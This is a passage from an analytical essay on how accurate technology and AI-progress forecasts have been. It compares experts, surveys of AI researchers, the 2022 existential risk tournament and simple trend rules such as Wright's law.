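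The models did better on both measures. Their median forecasts were closer to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Each method also gave a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The experts' ranges for 2030, which nobody can score yet, are also generally narrower than the models'. Economic forecasters showed similar overconfidence at horizons beyond a year.

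However, the median forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. When an expert and a model both overestimate, any weighted average of their forecasts is also too high, and putting more weight on the less accurate forecast increases the error.

Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. The experts apparently didn't foresee this change either. But the evidence comes from six related technologies in a single outcome year, so one shift could account for most of the errors. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases. Their overall result also doesn't show whether the experts fell further behind at longer horizons.

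Wind power provides another sign that the experts were too pessimistic. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists' cost forecasts were 50% lower in a 2020 survey than in a 2015 survey. The researchers attribute the change to cost reductions over those five years and to the further advances that the specialists expected. So the specialists' long-range forecasts, like those of economists, changed a lot in response to recent data. It won't be clear for many years whether they changed too much.

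*Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 dataset, cites recent findings that many projections are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries. In *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) say that the comparisons in which models have so far outperformed experts are initial and need more data. They had reason to expect experts to be too optimistic, since specialists might be tempted to promote their own technology. One hypothesis for the pessimism is that experts see the obstacles clearly but miss some of the ways around them, and that people are bad at judging how small improvements add up.

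Experts may be more useful when they rate a technology's traits than when they forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customised. The researchers then converted those ratings into a rate of cost reduction, using past data on technologies with similar traits. When they checked the method against past costs for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. In effect, the experts chose the reference class, and the rate came from past data. This could matter most for new technologies, which have too little history to fit a trend.

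### How trend forecasts go wrong over time

Larger studies have tested the trend rules without experts, fitting each rule only to data from before the forecast date.

Nagy and colleagues tested six rules on cost records between 10 and 39 years long. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind and the gap slightly larger at long horizons. The test probably overstates the advantage of Wright's law for predicting dates, because the law forecasts cost at a given level of production and the test didn't include the error of forecasting production. A rule that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

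Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as average errors did between rules. The choice of rule mattered less here than for US inflation, partly because the cost rules all extend a trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when Moore's law overpredicts, Wright's law usually does too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

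Errors also grew faster at longer horizons. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected the 2020 forecast to be off by a factor of about two and the 2030 forecast by a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond explain why this happens. They treat a cost as a random walk with drift, so each year adds the trend rate and a random shock. Their forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average past rate of change. This was more accurate on average than extending a line fitted through all the data, especially at short horizons. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

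$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, $h$ is the horizon in years and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term reflects future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from getting the trend rate slightly wrong, a mistake that is repeated every year. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the data record, and beyond that point most of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend.

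The table uses the formula to show the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

| Yearly changes used | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for these runs matched the data well. For solar modules in 2030, it gives a central forecast of $0.15 per watt, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42 and about a 5% chance that modules will be no cheaper than in 2013.

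Forecast errors fell steadily as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes used to make each forecast from 4 to 16. The pattern continued up to 35, although by then only five technologies had enough data. If trends often changed permanently, old data would have made the forecasts worse. This is a reason not to rely automatically on the most recent stretch of an AI trend, although METR's latest measurements have so far fit the faster recent rates better.

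Across the 53 technologies, yearly shocks were larger where costs fell faster, and the rate of improvement explained 87% of the variation in their size. That relationship implies that, for a ten-year forecast based on 16 past changes, the typical error equals about five years of progress for a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year and about four years for one whose cost falls by 40% a year. If AI behaves like these technologies, someone who extrapolates a very fast trend may therefore be wrong about the date by almost as much as someone who extrapolates a slow one.

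### Older forecasts, scored by method

Before these tests, researchers mostly judged technology forecasts by whether a predicted invention had arrived on time. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they looked less far ahead. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, so the pessimism about energy costs doesn't seem to be general among technology forecasters.

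Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and couldn't explain why. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a similar pattern among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. A panel of technologists later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Rapid, steady progress in computer hardware may have made those forecasts easier.

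Neither study is strong evidence about how much weight experts deserve. "Quantitative" covers more than trend extrapolation, and nobody calculated what a simple rule would have predicted for Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations. Open Philanthropy found that both studies had many of the scoring problems that make old long-range forecasts hard to learn from.

### Which technologies get counted

Selection may partly explain the good record of trend rules. Nagy and colleagues included every suitable series they could find, but required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which a technology that failed early is unlikely to have.

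Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. They used the full record to decide, so a forecaster working at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. The results barely changed when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but that test doesn't correct for the selection, because the remaining technologies had all improved. Several of the 13 were commodities such as crude oil and maize, which few people would have expected to keep getting cheaper.

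Nuclear power was also among the 13. The cost of its electricity in the United States generally rose, by a factor of two or three over several decades. This is strong evidence against the idea that new technologies get cheaper, but weaker evidence against extrapolation, because a rule that extends past trends can predict rising costs as easily as falling ones. Experts also did badly here. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Since experts were too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about solar, a single correction for bias would not have fixed both forecasts.

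A trend that has held for years can still change. Clean Air Task Force (2023), an advocacy group, blames planning around a single cost forecast for cancelled offshore wind projects and failed procurements in Britain and the United States. It also reports moderate cost increases for solar and onshore wind. Farmer and Lafond's tests include some breaks like these, so their error ranges partly account for them. At horizons beyond 11 years, they also found signs that progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, the opposite of what Meng and colleagues found for 2019. Trend forecasts can therefore miss in either direction, and a forecaster has little basis for assuming that AI will always outpace its trend because solar power did.

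### From a cost to the date of a new ability

A cost trend gives a date only if someone can specify the target cost. Farmer and Lafond give an example in which solar modules compete with a technology that is a third of the price in 2013 and never gets cheaper. If the price of solar keeps falling by about 10% a year, it matches the competitor's in about 11 years, in 2024. If the competitor had started at a tenth of the price, the same trend would take 23 years. A forecaster who assumed the wrong one of these two prices would be off by 12 years, even with a perfect forecast of the trend.

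Mistakes of this size shift the forecast date less when the trend is faster. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, misjudging the required length by the same factor of 3.3 shifts the date by only about six months, and misjudging it by a factor of 1,000 shifts it by about three years.

It is harder to know whether the measured quantity captures the ability at all. A watt of solar capacity is a fairly stable unit, though the module price leaves out installation and storage. Nagy and colleagues point out that other units change over time, since a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early one sold separately. Forecasters have no agreed unit for broad abilities such as running a company or doing original science. They can track a steady trend in something easier to measure for years without learning when such an ability will arrive. They still need expert judgment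 to decide which trend to use and what level of it would be enough.

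## AI researchers' surveys since 2016

Surveys don't need an agreed unit for measuring broad abilities, because they ask AI researchers directly when they expect AI to have them. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the best-known series, conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents also forecast dozens of narrower milestones, and enough of these forecasts can now be checked to give some idea of their accuracy.

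### The three surveys

All three surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to judge when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. A smaller group forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

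The table combines results from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
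| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's own date.

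That date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the jump, because authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. People with a special interest in the subject don't seem to have dominated the survey either. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

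These forecasts are now out of date. People still quote 2047 because it comes from the 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues described in early 2026 as the most recent large one. But its respondents answered before AI agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and before AI had proved any famous conjecture. The smaller expert panel polled in 2026 gave more recent forecasts for AGI.

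### How the wording changes the date

Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both questions. But in 2023, the first group's average curve reached 50% in 2040, and the second group's reached it in 2057. The headline date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, because nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

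The effect was similar in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked for a year gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. The pattern is less regular for narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) compared the two wordings for ten of the 2016 milestones. Asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

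Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much bigger difference. In 2023 it moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. In 2016 the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. Grace and her co-authors don't know why. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers, which may have made people think of particular obstacles. Some people may also, despite the instructions, have thought about when employers would adopt the machines.

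Other answers contradict each other too. In 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was three years earlier than the date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, even though HLMI would have to be able to solve such problems, since human workers sometimes do. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had been undergraduates. In 2016 those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. By 2023 the gap between Asia and the rest of the world was 11 years.

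Researchers from the same population, surveyed in the same month, gave 2040, 2057 or 2116 depending on the question. A larger sample makes the average answer to each question more precise, but it can't show which question's answer to trust. Anyone who uses 2047 as the experts' forecast should treat it as uncertain by decades, even before considering whether experts can forecast AI at all.

The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same. After trimming extreme answers, Grace and colleagues found that, among people asked for a year, the average wait until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (95% interval: 7.6 to 17.4 years). The surveys are good evidence that researchers expected HLMI much sooner in 2023 than they had in 2022, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

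### The 2016 milestones after six and a half years

The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore scored the forecasts in February 2023, using the median answers from respondents asked to give years. Ten milestones had been met, and Levermore estimates that the researchers had expected about nine. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Asterisk's 2023 retrospective on the same survey, also judged the overall pace "just right".

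Matching the total doesn't show that the researchers knew which milestones would come first. The table compares their Brier score, where lower is better, with the scores of some alternatives. Levermore calculated the scores for the researchers and for the altered versions of their forecasts. The other scores follow from the number of milestones met.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.21 |
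| 31% for every milestone (the share actually met) | 0.21 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |
| Researchers, with every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Researchers, with every wait shortened by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Researchers, with dates shuffled among milestones | 0.31 |
| No change (no milestone met) | 0.31 |

The researchers did much better than a no-change forecast, with a skill of about 0.3. But they only tied with a forecaster who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, a figure known only in hindsight. Levermore rounded most of the researchers' probabilities down and thinks that such shortcuts made their score 5% to 10% worse, so a more careful calculation might put them slightly ahead.

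The surveyed researchers had some idea of which milestones would be met first. Of the eight they thought at least 50% likely by then, four had been met, compared with six of the other 24. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

With so few milestones, a single judgement can change the result. Levermore counted the high-school essay milestone as unmet, while Asterisk counted it as met in 2022. Counting it as met raises the researchers' score to 0.24, slightly worse than a constant forecast at the new base rate.

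Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 forecast later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* argues that the 2022 respondents put several milestones five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had clearly reached already. If so, some of the error came from respondents not knowing what AI systems could do at the time.

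### Early, late and unmet

The next table gives the dates when the average curves, which combine both wordings, reached 50%. "By February 2023" means Levermore counted the milestone as met but the exact date is uncertain, so the error shown is a minimum. A task can also become feasible in the survey's sense up to a year before it is publicly demonstrated.

| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | Outcome | Arrival compared with forecast |
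|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker | 2016 | Early 2020 | July 2019 | 6 months earlier |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2016 | Mid-2023 | By February 2023 | At least 6 months earlier |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2016 | Early 2024 | By February 2023 | At least 1 year earlier |
| Write simple Python programs | 2016 | Mid-2024 | By February 2023 | At least 1.5 years earlier |
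| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | Early 2026 | 2022 | At least 3 years earlier |
| Answer open-ended questions using the web | 2016 | Early 2026 | By February 2023 | At least 3 years earlier |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2016 | Mid-2026 | By February 2023 | At least 3 years earlier |
| Explain its own moves in games | 2016 | Mid-2026 | By February 2023 | At least 3 years earlier |
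| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2016 | Early 2028 | By February 2023 | Nearly 5 years earlier, or more |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | November 2025 | 24 years earlier |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | October 2026 | 24 years earlier |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2016 | Mid-2019 | Unmet in 2023 | At least 3.5 years later |
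| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Unmet in 2023 | At least 1 year later |

The poker date is when Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker. Levermore also counted the milestones for sorting long lists and grouping unfamiliar images as met, but their dates aren't precise enough to show whether they came early or late.

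Late milestones are easy to overlook because nobody announces that a forecast date has passed without result. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations since 2023, but the milestone requires the speed and quality of a typical shop employee, and it is unclear whether any robot has reached both. The milestone of beating the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen was also unmet in February 2023, about half a year after its forecast date. Several other milestones, including phone banking and assembling any Lego set, had forecast dates between 2023 and 2026. Unless someone scores the whole list again, the table can't show what share of the forecasts came true on time.

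The largest errors are in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best student. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to take about 34 years to reach that ability.

The 2023 survey added the harder task of solving, without further human input, one problem from a list of long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Its 50% date was 27 years away, the latest of all 39 tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The same month, OpenAI released AI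 solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization.

The milestone therefore took about three years instead of 27. The forecast would still be off by about two decades if one excluded work guided by people and fully independent solutions were a few years away. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they nevertheless accepted that AI can now solve major problems.

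It is less clear whether AI has reached a related milestone. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously by 2045. That task includes deciding which theorems to prove, whereas mathematicians had posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Among people asked for a year, the forecast for this task hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved about six years closer. Researchers seem to have learned from ChatGPT that AI could write, without foreseeing how soon it would do mathematics.

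As on forecasting sites, the only questions settled so far about events that AI researchers expected to be far off are those where the event came early. These cases therefore do not show that researchers' long-range forecasts are always far too late.

A fairer test includes all five milestones from 2016 with 50% dates more than 15 years away: the Putnam contest, publishable theorems, a bestseller, mastering Go with only as much practice as a human player, and translating a newly discovered language. The median chances of reaching them within ten years were 5%, 5%, 1%, 10% and 20%, respectively. If the five were independent, the chance of reaching at least one in that time would be about 36%, so the Putnam result alone isn't strong evidence that the researchers were badly calibrated. The open-problem forecast is harder to defend, because a 50% date 27 years away probably implied only a small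 chance of success in the first three years.

### What a simple rule would have predicted

For most of these milestones, nobody can reconstruct a trend forecast from 2016 or 2023, because there was no long record of such things as laundry-folding speed or essay quality to extend. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted steady trends in some games and in computer vision but didn't turn them into dates for the milestones. By 2023 models had a few years of scores on mathematics tests, though METR's task-length measure didn't exist yet. Extending those scores could have suggested when a test would become too easy, but not what score would correspond to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

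An event-frequency rule needs less data. It assumes that AI has the same unknown chance of solving a famous open problem every year, and that every possible value of that chance was equally plausible at the start. After $k$ years without success, the chance of success within the next $k + 1$ years is 50% under this rule. By 2023, 67 years had passed without success since AI research began as a field in 1956, so the 50% date is 2091. If we count from the start of the deep-learning boom in 2012 instead, it is 2035.

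One version of the rule came 15 years closer to the outcome than the researchers' forecast did, and the other was 41 years further away. Nobody could have known in 2023 which starting year to choose. Both versions also predicted too late a date, so averaging either one with the researchers' forecast would not have removed the error.

The surveys include one rough extrapolation for HLMI, based on an approach by the economist Robin Hanson. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covers 20% of the distance in five years, the whole distance takes 25 years at the same pace, leaving 20 years to go. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labor.

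This outside-view model still relies partly on expert judgment, because the researchers estimated the distance themselves. Grace and colleagues also think it overestimates the time each area needs, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. On the other hand, human-level performance in a typical research area doesn't imply human-level performance at every task. HLMI hasn't arrived, so neither the extrapolation nor the direct HLMI forecast can be scored yet. But they differ by only five years, much less than the 17-year gap between the results of the two ways of asking the HLMI question.

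## The 2022 existential risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a more direct comparison of people with simple forecasting rules than surveys of AI researchers do. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It later compared their accuracy with that of two rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the past trend.

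The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute recruited the experts partly through organisations that work on existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The experts are therefore not a representative sample of specialists.

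*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then joined groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again. There were 59 questions by the paper's count and 172 by the institute's, probably because many questions covered several dates. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For questions about later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, which tests how well people know others' opinions more than how well they predict the future.

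By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants stopped updating at the end of October 2022, so every forecast scored so far looked less than three years ahead. The results can't show whether experts' accuracy relative to simple rules improves or worsens over longer horizons.

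### People against two simple rules

Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The median of their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The US inflation results also concern a panel's median, so it is fairer to compare them with this median than with the individual forecasts.

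Which group the forecasts came from mattered much less. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The institute partly attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. With unlikely events, a no-change rule leaves forecasters almost no room to do better. If an event has a true probability of $p$, a rule that gives it no chance has an expected Brier score of $p$. A forecaster who knows the true probability has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, so

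$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = p$$

For an event with a 2% chance, even a forecaster who knows the exact odds has a skill of only 0.02, so failing to beat the no-change rule on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster lacks knowledge.

Carelessness may also have hurt the individual scores. Some participants later recalled that others put in little effort, and that a few gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be correct. Using a fixed rule avoids such mistakes, and taking the median forecast removes most of their effect.

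In its summary of the results, the institute doesn't explain how it built the two rules or report how they did on the AI questions alone. Anyone who wants to apply the result to AI timelines needs to know both. For example, in *AI forecasting two years in*, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt (2023) recounts that a model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, from 7% to 50% in July 2022, during the tournament. A no-change forecast would have been 7% just before Minerva and 50% just after. If the 43-point rise counts as one year's progress, a straight line from there gives 93% for mid-2023.

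The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%. The later no-change forecast would have been about 20 points too low, and the straight-line forecast about 23 points too high. So the trend rule's good average over 38 questions is little help in choosing a trend rule for AI.

### AI progress and climate technology

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

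| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models contributed to all four results, so the surprises weren't independent. But the forecasts still did badly even if we count the four as one surprise, because all four results can't be more likely than the least likely one. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a probability of at most 8.6% for all four, and the superforecasters' at most 2.3%.

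A no-change forecast would have done even worse on the Olympiad question. It would have given AI no chance of gold and earned a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. There was also no series of AI results at the Olympiad for a trend rule to extend. The tournament's overall result therefore doesn't mean that simple rules would have predicted the gold medal.

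Part of the experts' lead on AI came from knowing about recent results. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their failure to predict Minerva's result. The experts may have heard about that result in time. The economists' advantage in forecasting current-quarter inflation also came largely from fresher information.

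The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts in later rounds, but their final ranges and the experts' still look too narrow. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that results would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile at about 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU, rather than the 5% a 95th percentile implies. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were about 15% and 30%.

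The participants also expected slow growth in spending on the largest AI training runs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch put yearly growth at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%. These experts included people from fields other than AI. After ten years, growth of 11% a year would roughly triple spending, while growth of 34% would multiply it by about 19.

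Epoch's figures are also estimates, so this comparison doesn't establish whose forecasts were accurate. It does show that the disagreement was about whether spending would keep rising at its past rate. Some teams in effect predicted a structural break, arguing that companies were cutting costs and that spending couldn't keep growing that fast for many more years.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Unless annual removals had fallen since 2022, they were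 at or below 0.01 million tonnes then, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, which may help explain why the two groups tied overall.

"Experts are too slow" is therefore a poor general rule. Moving every technology forecast earlier because of the AI results would have made the hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts worse. Experts on energy costs had likewise been too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about nuclear power. The tournament results may differ between technologies because a developer can release a better AI model to everyone at once, whereas hydrogen and carbon capture depend on plants that take years to finance and build. But that explanation was proposed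 after the results were known, and it rests on a handful of questions.

The rule isn't reliable even within AI. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI and found no evidence that the crowd generally underestimated or overestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews median benchmark forecasts for 2025, most of which were also fairly close.

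Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 were biased, but the size and direction of the bias depended on who was forecasting. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments those leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The same correction would therefore not suit all of these groups.

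### Short-range accuracy and views about 2100

Participants in the tournament disagreed most about the distant future. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either side's view.

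To test whether accuracy so far could help decide whom to trust, the institute compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their views on several risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate short-range forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

Karger and colleagues report that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. If two people expect much the same over the next three years, we can't use those years to tell which of them is right about 2100. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. A more charitable explanation is that someone who fears systems far more capable than any built by 2025 can, without contradiction, expect a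 few uneventful years followed by a dangerous period.

Short-range results are informative where the two sides disagreed. The experts gave the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should, on that question alone, now put the probability that the experts have it at about 79%. But the risk of extinction also depends on whether people can control very capable systems, and a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about that.

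Short-range skill could still be relevant at long range despite the zero correlations. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.15 to stand out from chance, and a noisy measure of skill makes any real link look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views about 2100 would show up as 0.15. Accuracy on AI questions might also be linked to views about AI risk even if accuracy across all 38 questions isn't.

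The tournament provides no evidence for choosing among long-range forecasters by their short-range scores. This weakens the usual case for preferring superforecasters' forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which is based on their short-range record.

The same problem now affects forecasts made by AI. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which language models estimate the probability of catastrophes. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) supports this use of the models by noting that the best ones are now close to superforecasters in accuracy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions.

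### Questions about 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. They include the share of electricity from solar and wind, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon captured from the air, and the global temperature. Others cover nuclear weapon use, deadly public health emergencies, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US GDP from software and information services.

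One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one (99% divided by 91%), because both groups expected that outcome. The second result would therefore be almost no evidence about which group understands AI timelines better. The answer also depends on Bostrom's judgement of what counts as AGI.

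The 2030 results will extend the scored forecasts from about three years ahead to about eight. The institute plans to check whether the forecasters who were accurate by 2025 are still accurate then, and whether good forecasters at that range hold different views about existential risk. If it also rescores the two simple rules using only data from 2022, it can see whether forecasters' accuracy relative to the rules improves or worsens between three and eight years ahead.

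## AI benchmarks and task length in 2025 and 2026

The tournament's next large set of results is due in 2030, but AI benchmarks give much faster feedback. Two recent projects asked people to forecast benchmark results a year or less ahead. These forecasts cover too short a period to show whether experts' advantage fades over many years, but they can be compared with trend lines fitted to AI itself.

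### The AI Digest survey for 2025

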